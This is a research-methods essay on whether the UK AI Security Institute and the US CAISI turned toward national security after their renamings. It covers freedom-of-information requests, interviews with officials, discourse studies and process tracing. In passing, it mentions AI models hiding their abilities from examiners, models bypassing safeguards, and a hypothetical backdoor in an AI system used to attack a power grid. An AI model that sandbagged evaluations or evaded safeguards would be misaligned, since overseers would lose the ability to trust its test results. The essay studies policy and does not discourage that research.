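> Please send me the following records about the AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025: (1) drafts of the press release that announced the new name that day, and the written advice asking ministers to approve it, from 1 September 2024 onwards; (2) the institute's risk register as it stood on 30 September 2024 and 30 September 2025; (3) for each secondment agreement between the institute and another public body in force on either of those dates, the name of the body, the start and end dates, and a one-sentence description of the role, without anyone's name; and (4) a log of the institute director's meetings with the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence in October 2024 and October 2025, with the date, organizations and subject of each. If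 you withhold part of a record, please release the rest. Please give the title, date and exemption for each record you withhold. If the request would exceed the cost limit, please tell me which item takes longest.

The opening sentence gives both names because officials don't always use the new one. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) still refers to the "UK AI Safety Institute" when describing an agreement from July 2025. The sentence doesn't need to mention the Act because, according to DSIT's guidance, requesters did not have to name the law they were using.

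Item 1 could show when "security" first appeared and why. If the advice was to end work on bias, the renaming accompanied a real change. If the advice was only that the new name described existing work better, as Kyle told Parliament, the change was more likely a relabelling. Officials might cite section 35 to withhold the advice, but the case for protecting policy discussions usually weakens once ministers have announced a decision.

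Item 2 is a request for the institute's risk register, a list of what managers thought could go wrong, often with a score for each risk. A new entry on leaks of classified material would suggest closer work with security agencies. But risk registers mostly cover dangers to the organization, such as losing staff, so this one wouldn't show which dangers from AI mattered most to the institute.

Item 3 adapts a request in The National Archives' *Secondments from AI & Tech Companies*, which asked for the number of secondees, where they came from, the dates of their secondments and their duties. The National Archives held none of this information. AISI might hold a lot of it, but section 23 would probably let it withhold details of staff who came from GCHQ, so a list with no GCHQ staff would not prove that AISI had none.

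Item 4 covers the same month in two years, one before the renaming and one after, to allow for seasonal differences and limit the search. AISI changed directors in between, so some differences may reflect an individual director's habits. The log should be compared with the work of the joint teams.

The final requests are meant to yield useful information even if the department refuses the others. British departments do not normally have to provide an index like the American one, so it helps to request titles and dates separately. In a tribunal case about a Home Office refusal, reproduced by Open Court Data, the ICO continued to defend its decision on national security grounds but made an exception for some report titles.

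An American version of the request should go to NIST and list each name CAISI has had. It should ask for a fee waiver and, as Protect Democracy did, for records of the search terms used and the files searched. The two versions of the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements would be obvious documents to request. The companies could object under Exemption 4, but even the dates and headings would help.

### ARIA and the limits of the Act

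The FOI Act does not cover the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. Ministers excluded ARIA when they created it, to spare a small agency the administrative burden. By March 2026 it had 86 staff and had committed hundreds of millions of pounds, including to a programme called Safeguarded AI.

ARIA is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so researchers can see its internal papers only if it chooses to share them. They can still request its correspondence with AISI from the Cabinet Office, including the two bodies' collaboration agreement of July 2025. If AISI passed some of its research to ARIA, fewer records would be available even though nobody had invoked national security. The exemption is poor evidence of securitization, because ministers justified it on grounds of speed rather than a threat.

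### Can refusals show securitization?

The number of requests for AI risk records refused under national security exemptions is an imperfect measure of securitization. It should rise if officials increasingly see AI risk as a security matter, but it also depends on what people ask for and who answers.

Suppose a department cites national security in 10 per cent of its replies to requests about costs and events, and in 50 per cent of its replies to requests about work with security bodies. In one year it receives 80 requests about costs and events and 20 about security bodies, and cites national security 18 times. The next year it receives 40 and 60, and cites it 34 times. The total nearly doubles although officials have treated each kind of request the same way in both years. This could easily happen after a department is renamed, because a new name with "security" in it prompts people to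 ask about security.

DSIT's replies show how a change in the questions can create a trend. In spring 2025 it refused three requests connected with ministers' use of chatbots. DSIT's *Response* (2025) concerned four junior ministers, and DSIT's *FOI2025-00262* (2025) concerned ministers across the government. The third, DSIT's *FOI2025-00211* (2025), was for a copy of its reply to a journalist who had asked for Kyle's ChatGPT history. Together with the four 2024 responses, they make a misleading series:

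| Date of request | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | Cost of the Bletchley summit | Released |
| 12 September 2024 | Advisers' interests | Partly released |
| 20 September 2024 | AISI's conference | Partly released |
| 28 September 2024 | Organizations connected with the conference | Released |
| 14 March 2025 | Four ministers' chatbot records | Withheld |
| 19 March 2025 | Reply about Kyle's ChatGPT history | Withheld |
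| 1 April 2025 | All ministers' chatbot records | Refused |

Seven published responses are far too few to establish a trend in disclosure, and departments do not publish every reply. All four requests made before AISI was renamed produced at least some information and all three made afterwards failed, but the later requests were not about AI risk work.

The Cabinet Office's published statistics on the exemptions each department uses do not separate AISI from the rest of DSIT. DSIT's section 24 refusals would have included those of its disinformation team, so the total could have risen because of an election.

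The staff answering requests also changed when AISI moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office handles many records from the centre of government, and its FOI staff may be more cautious than DSIT's were. If it refuses in 2027 to release something DSIT released in 2024, the refusal might therefore reflect that caution rather than securitization. Sending the Cabinet Office a similar request about a civilian team that moved with AISI would help to test this.

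Researchers can make the most useful comparison by repeating a request that succeeded. For example, an earlier request obtained a list of the organizations connected with AISI's conference, and a researcher could ask for the equivalent list from a similar event in 2026. If the Cabinet Office withheld it under section 23 or 24 but released comparable lists for civilian conferences, that would be fairly good evidence that officials had come to treat AISI's contacts as a security matter. Former officials might be able to explain the decision in interviews.

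## Interviews with officials

When the UK government renamed AISI, it announced that protecting national security and preventing crime "will become founding principles" of its approach to AI "from today". In his later statement to Parliament, headed "AI Security Institute", Kyle wrote that the same aims "will continue to be a driving principle". Only the first wording describes a change. Earlier drafts, if a department released them, might show when the wording changed, but a researcher would probably have to ask someone who worked on it to find out why.

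Interviews can also settle smaller conflicts between documents. Kyle wrote in a letter that AISI's scientists "collaborate closely" with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, but in his statement the same day he described the partnership as a future one. A scientist at the laboratory could say when the joint work began.

Discontinued work is especially hard to trace through documents. If a manager cancels a study before anyone has signed a contract or published a result, the staff move to other work and may be the only people outside management who know the study existed.

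Interviews can also show how staff sort problems into "safety" and "security". Muller (2025), in *Contesting the AI-Cybersecurity Nexus*, observed that British policy discourse was merging AI with cybersecurity, which people had previously seen as separate, but staff may not think the same way. A researcher could write short descriptions of tests on cards and ask each interviewee to sort them into "safety", "security", "both" or "neither". The most informative cards would be those that are hard to sort, such as a test of whether a model hides its abilities from its examiners. Kyle's statement includes dangers from "the models themselves" in the Security Institute's mission, but an engineer might well call that test safety work.

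### Recent studies

Since the two renamings, researchers have interviewed officials about AI risk, but mostly to collect advice. In November 2025, the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) published *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report on how the US government could bring in outside AI experts within days or weeks of a national security crisis. LawAI's researchers interviewed current and former officials who had worked on AI policy and national security, consulted experts outside government and searched public sources.

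Several interviewees described a shortage of AI specialists, and some stressed how few people understand both AI and biology, or both AI and cybersecurity. One called CAISI the government's leading group for assessing AI. The report puts CAISI's staff at just over 20, which fits the estimates based on NIST's budget.

The study is less useful as evidence of securitization. LawAI defines "AI security talent" as people with the technical skills to handle AI risks to national security, including accidents as well as attacks. LawAI chose this label, so the interviews are not evidence that officials would have used it themselves. Officials also have an interest in saying that their agencies need more staff. It is more telling that, when discussing an imagined attack on the power grid through a hidden backdoor in an AI system, government experts told LawAI that the response team would probably include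 CAISI alongside the FBI and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. At least some officials therefore expected a standards body to help in a security emergency, although this role was still hypothetical.

RAND and the AI security company Irregular began their study *AI Security Priorities* (2026) by inviting 30 experts to interviews. They spoke to five, including an American official and a British one, for about an hour each. The interviews helped them draw up a preliminary list of 60 possible research projects. Five interviews can be enough for that purpose, and the researchers did not claim the sample was representative.

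Other researchers have used workshops. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three online workshops and individual consultations, involving 39 experts in all. The workshops brought officials together with people from AI companies and civil society. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop held under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Workshops are good for collecting a range of opinions quickly, but they are a poor setting for asking why a manager dropped a project, since the manager's colleagues, or people from the company whose model the project tested, may be in the room.

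None of these studies was designed to establish whether AISI or CAISI had changed its work. Doing so would require a different sample and much more specific questions.

### Choosing people and reaching them

The most valuable interviewees are those who did the same kind of job before and after the renaming. The sample should also include senior managers, who know why decisions were made, junior staff, who know what happened next, and former staff, who may speak more freely. People at partner bodies can describe the institute from outside. For AISI, Kyle's letter lists these as the Home Office, the defence laboratory, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre.

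Security clearance affects who can talk and what they can discuss. According to the AI Security Institute, vetting requirements vary by role and some roles need none. Interviewing only staff without clearance would probably miss the most sensitive work. The institute can also sponsor visas for technical staff. Employees whose right to stay in Britain depends on their job have more to lose by speaking, so researchers should be cautious about pressing them if they are reluctant.

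*Secrecy and Methods in Security Research*, a 2020 volume edited by Marieke de Goede, Esmé Bosma and Polly Pallister-Wilkins, is the main guide to fieldwork of this kind. Its introduction, *Navigating secrecy in security research* (Bosma, de Goede and Pallister-Wilkins 2020), explains that researchers often don't know at first who the gatekeepers are, the people who can grant access, and that they have to keep negotiating access after the first meeting. At an AI institute the obvious gatekeeper is the press office, but it may offer only people used to giving the official account. The researchers who wrote the institute's technical papers are often easier to approach directly.

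Most researchers then ask each interviewee to suggest others. These referrals build trust, but they also bias the sample, because people tend to recommend colleagues who agree with them. Suppose a quarter of an institute's staff think the renaming changed their work. A researcher starts with one of them, and every interviewee, whatever their view, makes 80 per cent of their referrals to people who share it. The share of interviewees who think their work changed will be 80 per cent in the first round of referrals, 68 per cent in the second and 61 per cent in the third, still more than twice the share among all staff. Starting with several people who don't know each other and limiting the number of referrals from each person both reduce the bias. The researcher should also record who recommended whom.

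Refusals will shrink the sample further. One in six of the experts RAND and Irregular approached accepted the invitation. If CAISI's staff accepted at the same rate, a researcher who wrote to all of them would get three or four interviews. Researchers could also make too many requests. Bosma and colleagues describe how aid organizations at the Za'atari refugee camp in Jordan grew tired of the many researchers who visited and began to screen their projects. Only a few governments have an AI institute, so these institutes could become over-researched in the same way.

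### Consent and anonymity

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is a useful model for interviewing officials, although its interviewees worked for companies. The interviewers explained how they would protect anonymity, then obtained verbal consent. The paper describes participants only in general terms, such as "Former Frontier AI Company" and "Research Scientist".

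Labels like these protect people less in a tiny organization. Suppose only two of CAISI's biologists were there before it was renamed in June 2025. If a report quoted "a CAISI biologist who worked there before and after the renaming", colleagues could narrow the speaker down to two people, and each of those two would know whether it was the other. "A technical official" would be safer. Even then, a distinctive anecdote can identify the speaker, so before publication, interviewees should see the passages that draw on their interviews.

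A signed consent form can endanger an interviewee because it links their name to the study. Bosma and colleagues faced this problem with an EU grant for research on migration. The funder expected written consent and open access to the data, but the people they planned to interview needed confidentiality to stay safe. They could not fully satisfy both demands. For interviews with officials, it seems best to obtain verbal consent and to publish the questions and coding rules but not the transcripts.

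Recording makes quotations more accurate but may make officials more cautious. RAND and Irregular's researchers made no recordings and relied on notes taken during and just after each call. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a study of Australian infrastructure companies, researchers recorded interviews with 27 senior leaders, had the recordings transcribed and removed identifying details. Three of the researchers coded the first six interviews together to agree on categories, then coded the rest separately. If officials will not allow a recording, two researchers can take notes independently and compare them the same day.

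Researchers should tell officials that they are not seeking classified information, since disclosing it can be a crime. They should also avoid making first contact through work email if possible, because messages held by a public body are open to freedom-of-information requests and the official's employer may read them. Bosma and colleagues advise students against undercover work in secretive organizations for ethical and safety reasons, though some researchers have defended it.

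### Asking about tasks before labels

It is better to ask about particular months, projects and people, and to leave the new name until the end, because a question such as "Did the renaming change your work?" is likely to get the official answer. The following sequence of questions, with invented answers, is for someone who worked at AISI throughout 2024 and 2025.

| Question | Answer that supports relabelling | Answer that supports a real change |
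|---|---|---|
| What took up most of your time in October 2024, and in October 2025? | "Cyber tests both times, on newer models." | "In 2024 I studied how chatbots affect people's welfare. A year later I was testing whether they help fraudsters." |
| Which projects stopped or started between those months, and who decided? | "One stopped because we had finished it." | "We dropped one halfway through because it no longer fitted the remit." |
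| Who outside the institute commented on your test plans? | "The same defence scientists as before." | "The Home Office started choosing which crimes we tested." |
| "Societal impacts" became "societal resilience" in the institute's public materials. What did that team do differently? | "Nothing. The experiments were already running." | "It stopped measuring unequal outcomes." |
| When did you first hear the new name, and how did your managers explain it? | "Just before the speech. They told us to carry on." | "Months before. They used it to explain the new priorities." |

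The fourth question is based on a change that Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, report from press coverage. They add that references to AI creating "unequal outcomes" disappeared from the institute's materials. Changes in wording can't show that the renaming was a "fundamental pivot", as they call it, but the people who ran the experiments could say whether anything else changed.

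The dates in the answers matter as much as the content. If a scientist moved from welfare studies to fraud tests in May 2024, the work changed nine months before the name did, which would support the view that practice came first. October is a useful month to ask about because the model freedom-of-information request covers the director's meetings for two months, including October, so the researcher could compare the answers with the log.

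### Recording what people refuse to say

Bosma and colleagues argue that researchers should study the barriers they meet as well as try to get past them. They cite a description of officials' tactics as "spins, stalls, or shutdowns". A researcher can log every unanswered email, referral to the press office and declined interview question, with the date and any reason given. *Secrecy Vignettes* (de Goede, 2020), in the same volume, encourages researchers to include accounts of such encounters in their published work.

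As with refused freedom-of-information requests, why interviewees decline questions matters more than how many they decline. When an interviewee declines one, the interviewer can ask who would have to approve an answer. If an AI company would, the obstacle is probably commercial. If an intelligence agency would, the refusal is evidence that a security body controls information about the work, particularly if staff could discuss similar work freely in 2024. Some officials will be vague for other reasons. The immigration agencies Boswell studied had an interest in keeping their goals unclear, and a young institute may have the same interest.

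Researchers can also overvalue what officials hide. Bosma and colleagues warn against assuming that secret knowledge is deeper or more authentic, and note that the subjects professionals find sensitive are not always the most interesting for research. An official's account of an ordinary planning meeting may reveal more about priorities than a hint about a classified test.

### Four ways interviews mislead

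Distortion by hindsight is the hardest failing to detect, because the interviewee may be sincere. Someone who has spent two years at a "Security Institute" may remember its early work as more focused on security than it was. Documents from the time are the best check. The UK government wrote in AISI's founding document that governments needed "technical and sociotechnical expertise", which suggests an interest in AI's effects on society as well as in weapons. Job postings and contracts from 2024 can show how much of that interest led to work. Journalism from before the renaming also helps, such as TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), published a month earlier. The online article was modified in April 2026, so a researcher should look for an archived copy.

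Serving officials may also be loyal to the current official position. Few employees would want to contradict Kyle's assurance that the institute's priorities had not changed. Their answers may still be true, as AISI's 2024 contracts suggest. Internal papers written before the announcement, such as risk registers and advice to ministers, are better evidence than later statements because the officials who wrote them did not yet have a public position to defend.

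Former staff can have the opposite bias. A scientist whose project was cancelled may conclude that the whole institute has abandoned its purpose. The project's publications and contracts can confirm when it ended, and staff charts may show whether other teams shrank. The researcher should also note when each person left, because someone who resigned in March 2025 cannot describe the institute in 2026. Many former staff have no grievance. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at AISI, talks about models that bypass safeguards in ways institutions had not fully expected. He now works for an AI safety non-profit, which may also influence what he emphasizes.

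Finally, officials are good at repeating public messages. Before defining an AI safety institute, a guest interviewed by Lawfare remarked that "we had very specific government language". Most interviewees don't warn that they are using official wording. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak says that companies "can’t be left to mark their own homework". His remark gives a reason for having an institute but doesn't describe what its staff do.

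A researcher can spot repeated official language by comparing transcripts with press releases and ministers' statements. The phrase "serious AI risks with security implications" appears in both Kyle's letter and his statement to Parliament. An interviewee who uses it has probably read the official material, so the next step is to ask for a recent example and check it against test reports or meeting logs. If ten officials repeat the phrase and none can give an example, their interviews are in effect one source, the department's press office.

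## What the records show that official statements miss

Most published research on the securitization of AI analyses what officials and experts say. This work can show how a government presents AI, and researchers can then compare the records with that presentation.

### What studies of speech have found

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) studied 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific groups and the press. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "threat", "adversary" and "regulation", then recorded how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. They distinguished threat-based texts, which name an enemy and call for urgent action, from risk-based texts, which call for precautions. This distinction is similar to the one Corry drew between security policy and risk policy.

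Some government texts were threat-based and others were not, apparently depending on who wrote them. In a report by the National Security Commission on AI, which mentions China 696 times, "militarization" made up 10.7 per cent of the codings and "regulation" 3.3 per cent. In President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, the figures were 1.6 and 20.3 per cent. Most of the threat-based texts came from Trump's first term, so Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells considered whether the president mattered more than the institution, but they found the evidence inconclusive. Scientific groups mostly described AI as a danger to all of humanity.

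Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), made developers of the largest models report their training and test results to the government. It based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that the requirement could easily pass for normal politics, because drug and aviation companies face similar rules. Recording the legal power behind each measure would reveal the requirement's basis in defence law, which a count of the order's language misses.

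Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official AI texts from the EU, the United States and China, all from 2023 to 2025. Their software moved a 15-word window through the texts and recorded which terms appeared together. They measured the association between two terms with normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI = ln[p(a,b) / (p(a) × p(b))] / −ln p(a,b)

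Here p(a) and p(b) are the shares of windows that contain each term, and p(a,b) is the share that contain both. A score of 1 means the terms always appear together, and 0 means they appear together as often as they would by chance.

In the EU texts, the term most closely associated with "safety" was "health" (0.52). In the American texts it was "robustness" (0.38), followed by "reliability" (0.34), and in the Chinese texts it was "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words for different things. The EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimize, and China as part of the social order.

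The American result is fragile because "robustness" seems to occur only once in the whole American collection, as does "reliability". Guo and Zhang's counts imply that the American texts produced only about 2,000 windows. "Robustness" appears in 15 of them, which is the number of successive windows a single occurrence falls into. Of those 15, 14 also contain "safety", compared with about two expected by chance. The EU result is much better supported, because "health" appears in 975 windows, 715 of which also contain "safety".

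The Chinese result has a different problem, which is that the word *anquan* means both safety and security. Zhao wants engineers to use another word, *anbao*, for security for this reason. If China had an AI safety institute and renamed it an AI security institute, as happened with AISI, its Chinese name could stay the same.

Other scholars had described how governments increasingly use regulation to provide security. In *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation*, Mügge (2023) argues that the reverse also happens, with security aims entering rules that previously served commercial ones. Mügge illustrates this with the EU's emerging AI rules, describing a still undecided struggle over whether AI's military implications and the EU's alliance with the United States should shape them. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security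 purposes. This suggests that the EU kept military and security matters fairly separate from its commercial AI rules, at least in law.

None of the three studies was designed to show whether AISI's or CAISI's work changed. None focuses on Britain, and Guo and Zhang combine texts from all three years, so their results cannot show a shift in 2025. Guo and Zhang also warn that policy texts describe how governance should ideally work, which may differ from how it is administered day to day.

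### Whether the name or the work came first

The dates in the records, set beside those of the announcements, give a rough answer for each institute.

| Date | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | GCHQ's director already sits on the taskforce's advisory board | |
| November 2023 | AISI launches with a remit that includes bias | The government announces its institute, with tasks that include reducing discrimination |
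| February 2024 | AISI buys cyber evaluations and attacks on safeguards | |
| August 2024 | | The institute signs testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI |
| November 2024 | AISI buys an analysis of how criminals might defeat safeguards | The institute sets up TRAINS with defence and security agencies |
| January 2025 | | Trump orders a review of actions taken under Biden's order |
| February 2025 | Ministers rename AISI and announce a criminal misuse team | |
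| June 2025 | | The commerce secretary renames CAISI and gives it a new task list |
| July 2025 | A £5 million contract for cyber and autonomy tests begins | |
| Later in 2025 | A director from GCHQ takes over | |
| June 2026 | | Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA a role in the deployment of frontier models |
| July 2026 | Ministers announce AISI's move to the Cabinet Office | |
| September 2026 | | Trump orders agencies to say "super intelligence" |

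In Britain, AISI was doing at least some security work before it was renamed. It began buying cyber evaluations five months before the election that brought Kyle's party to power, so officials cannot have been preparing for Kyle's announcement of the new name. AISI's formal links with security bodies grew closer when it was renamed and afterwards.

In the United States, security work began before the renaming, and the larger steps came a year after it. TRAINS and the first testing agreements date from the Biden administration, so they were not preparation for Lutnick's changes. In the White House order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump writes that advanced AI capabilities "introduce new national security considerations". The order gives the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency roles in the deployment of frontier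 models. A national security memorandum followed three days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the fact sheet for the June order, reviews Trump's earlier AI policies. Its list starts with the removal of Biden's policies, a plan to cut regulation and a ban on federal use of models with "ideological biases or social agendas". A reader relying on that list would not expect an intelligence agency to be taking on a larger role.

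The order's drafting history also shows that security competed with commercial interests. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that a draft asked developers to submit models voluntarily up to 90 days before release. Industry representatives argued that this would delay their products, and the signed order reduced the period to 30 days. If officials had seen AI as an existential threat, they would probably have insisted on more than 30 days' voluntary notice.

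The removal of other subjects is more closely tied to the institutes' new names. British ministers ruled out a focus on bias on the day they renamed AISI. The American task list of June 2025 left out discrimination, although the process had started earlier. Within days of taking office, Trump ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's AI order (Federal Register, 2025). But the evidence that these subjects disappeared comes mostly from official texts. Nobody seems to have established from contracts, job postings or interviews how much work either institute had done on them.

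### A new name with the same definition

Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 is close to a controlled experiment in renaming. Dickey's *AI by any other name* explains that agencies must use "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not laws. The order uses the existing legal definition of AI, so the new term covers the same systems. Agencies do not have to rewrite old contracts or regulations.

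The official reasons for the "Super Intelligence" rebrand had little to do with danger. In the order, Trump writes of "limitless opportunities", and he had earlier polled X users on alternatives such as "Extreme Intelligence", according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026). On 4 December Trump said that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that", which falls well short of claiming that AI threatens the nation's existence.

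CAISI's list of six tasks barely changed after the order. In the version that NIST published afterward, "SI" appears nine times where the June 2025 version had "AI". NIST still lists the "Department of Defense" as a partner, although Trump had ordered that department to call itself the Department of War. Somebody probably replaced the abbreviation in the 2025 text and left the rest alone. The new version also says that CAISI works on standards with "NIST staff" instead of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. That edit may be older than the order, so the best baseline would be an archived copy from early September 2026.

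The experiment isn't perfect, because other things changed at about the same time. By 4 October, Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary as members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force's name isn't evidence of securitization. Putting an intelligence chief in charge of an AI body could be, but what the force does matters more.

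Agencies have been uneven in replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found on 6 December that officials were mostly complying, but both terms still appeared on several departments' websites. The State Department described a supply-chain agreement as its main effort on "Super Intelligence", then used "AI" four times further down the page. The Department of Energy announced awards for "Super Intelligence" research, but half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their titles.

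Newsroom America's summary mentions other lapses. The Pentagon announced a project in the old terms a day after the order, and the Federal Trade Commission wrote "superintelligence" as one word. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, by contrast, asked companies for "SI-powered" surveillance of detention centres. How quickly an agency switched may depend on its leaders. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) uses internal documents and meeting recordings to describe how senior NASA officials pushed staff to switch faster.

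The legal definition could still change. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to submit proposed legislation defining "super intelligence". No proposal appears to have become public by 6 December, but Kratsios may have met the deadline, because the order did not require publication. Only Congress can change the statute, and Giella quotes Representative Ted Lieu's promise that Congress will not use the new term for AI in general. If Congress did adopt a narrower definition that covered only the most advanced systems, later records would no longer be comparable with earlier ones, even after a researcher had corrected for the wording.

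### Repairing keyword searches

For researchers, the order immediately breaks any data series on job postings or contracts built by searching for "AI". In its alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the law firm Wiley expects the new term to spread through invitations to bid and other procurement documents.

Suppose agencies publish 100 relevant notices in the three months before the order, 40 from defence bodies and 60 from civilian ones, and all of them contain "AI". In the next three months they publish the same numbers, but only 30 of the defence notices and 15 of the civilian ones contain "AI". A search would find 45 notices instead of 100, and the defence share would rise from 40 to 67 per cent. Although only the wording had changed, government interest in AI would appear to have fallen by more than half and become much more military.

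Several steps can repair the series:

1. Search for "AI", "SI", "artificial intelligence", "super intelligence" and "superintelligence" together.
2. Check by hand what "SI" stands for. NIST is America's measurement agency, and in its documents "SI" often means the International System of Units. "Superintelligence" also needs checking, because before the order it usually meant a hypothetical AI that surpasses the best human minds.
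3. Replace all of these terms with one neutral word before anyone codes the text, so that the wording does not give away a notice's date.
4. Repeat the search with terms the order does not affect, such as "frontier model", "red teaming" and the names of known suppliers. A series that changes only under the first search probably reflects vocabulary.
5. Record the date of the original contract as well as the latest amendment, since the order leaves existing contracts alone.

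California can serve as a comparison for some purposes. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence", so the wording of their notices should stay consistent over time.

Researchers can also use the order to test a measure of securitization, by applying it to civilian programmes whose work did not change in autumn 2026. If the measure shows a shift at the end of September, it is detecting a change in wording rather than in the work, and its results for February or June 2025 are doubtful too.

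### Process tracing

Dates can rule out some explanations of the turn towards security, but several usually remain. Process tracing tests a causal explanation of one case against the sequence and detail of events. Two of its basic tests have names from the political scientist Stephen Van Evera:

- A hoop test looks for evidence that should exist if the explanation is true. An explanation that fails is probably wrong, but passing proves little, because rival explanations may pass too.
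- A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very hard to account for in any other way. Finding it comes close to proof, but not finding it means little, since officials rarely write such things down.

The difference is easier to see with numbers. A researcher can update the odds of an explanation as follows:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the explanation is true / probability if it is false)

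Suppose the researcher starts by giving the explanation a 50 per cent probability. In the hoop test, the evidence has a 95 per cent chance of appearing if the explanation is true and a 60 per cent chance if it is false. Finding the evidence raises the explanation's probability only to 61 per cent, but not finding it lowers the probability to 11 per cent. In the smoking-gun test, the evidence has a 20 per cent chance of appearing if the explanation is true and a 2 per cent chance if it is false. Finding the evidence raises the probability to 91 per cent, but not finding it lowers the probability only to 45 per cent.

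The probabilities are guesses in practice, but writing them down before looking at the evidence makes it harder to treat every discovery as confirmation.

### Four explanations of the turn towards security

| Explanation | Hoop test | Smoking gun | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securitization | Security bodies gain influence over the work | An internal paper in which officials restrict civilian research because of a threat | The US passes; Britain passes on paper |
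| Relabelling to protect funds | The work predates the label, and its funding was in doubt | Budget advice that recommends the label as a way to keep the money | The work predates the label in both countries; evidence on funding is weaker |
| Growth in AI's dangerous capabilities | Security work expands after tests show more danger | A decision paper that cites a particular test result | Plausible for 2026, weaker for the names |
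| Avoidance of the word "safety" | The word disappears while much of the work it described continues | A draft in which officials reject a name because it contains "safety" | The US passes; Britain is mixed |

The case for securitization is strongest in the United States, where the NSA has a growing role in testing, CAISI is seeking recruits with top secret clearances, and the Commerce Department suddenly suspended two Anthropic models. Even a scholar who defines securitization strictly as a speech act might count the suspension as an exceptional measure if officials justified it by citing a threat. In Britain, AISI's joint team with the Home Office and its partnership with the defence laboratory also suggest securitization, but no public record shows a security body choosing AISI's tests.

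Agencies in American homeland security have recast old work to win new money, so there is good precedent for relabelling to protect funds. CAISI had reason to fear for its budget because the Biden administration had created it and its parent agency, NIST, faced deep cuts. An official who wanted to save it would have been wise to emphasize weapons and Chinese models, but the same justification did not protect NIST's quantum and biotechnology work from proposed cuts. The motive is harder to find in Britain, where the previous government had promised AISI funding for the rest of the decade. A new government could have broken that promise, so advice to ministers from late 2024 would be worth requesting.

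Perhaps officials were simply responding to what AI could do. Between 2023 and 2026, models became much better at finding and exploiting software flaws and at answering questions useful to someone making a biological weapon. Any competent institute would have tested for these dangers more often, whatever its name. This explanation is compatible with securitization, which, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out, depends on whether others find the claim of a threat persuasive, not on whether the danger is real.

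Growing model capabilities explain the increase in cyber testing well, but they do not explain why ministers ruled out a focus on bias or why AISI was renamed. They are also a weaker explanation for early 2024, when AISI was already buying cyber evaluations of much weaker models because of what officials expected models to do. Better safeguards could help distinguish this explanation from securitization. If they made models much less useful to attackers, an institute that followed the evidence would move people to other work. If security agencies instead kept control and the secrecy remained, something besides capabilities would be sustaining the arrangement.

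Politicians' wish to avoid the word "safety" best explains the names. On 11 February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Kyle renamed AISI three days later. In Washington, the planned name contained "safety" until days before the announcement, which suggests a late political decision. The final name did not mention security either, despite the new security tasks, so avoiding the old word seems to have mattered more than advertising the new mission.

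Britain's record fits this explanation less well. Two months after the renaming, DSIT still used the title "International AI Safety Report" when advertising for help with the project. Officials who wanted to avoid the word "safety" altogether would probably have changed the title. Perhaps ministers cared only about the name foreign politicians would see, or perhaps they couldn't easily rename an international project.

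The explanations can be combined, because they account for different events. Most likely, Britain's AISI was already doing a good deal of security work, and ministers chose a name that suited both that work and the politics of early 2025. In the United States, the wish to avoid the word "safety" probably explains the name chosen in June 2025, while securitization and growing capabilities together explain the events of 2026. Relabelling to protect funds is possible in both countries but has the least direct evidence. A single internal document could change any of these judgements.

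### When the records disagree

CAISI's task list is almost entirely about security and competition, but only three of the eight job postings from 2026 were mainly about threats. The task list is better evidence of what CAISI is allowed to do, and the postings are better evidence of what it wanted new staff to do. Test reports and interviews would be better evidence of how existing staff divide their time, which neither the list nor the postings show.

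CAISI's budget records also conflict. Its 2027 request pointed to growth, while its available money was probably falling. Appropriations and obligations are better evidence than the request of how much work CAISI could do.

Where CAISI's task list and its testing agreements conflict over classified work, the agreements should carry more weight, because their terms govern what CAISI and the developers do together.

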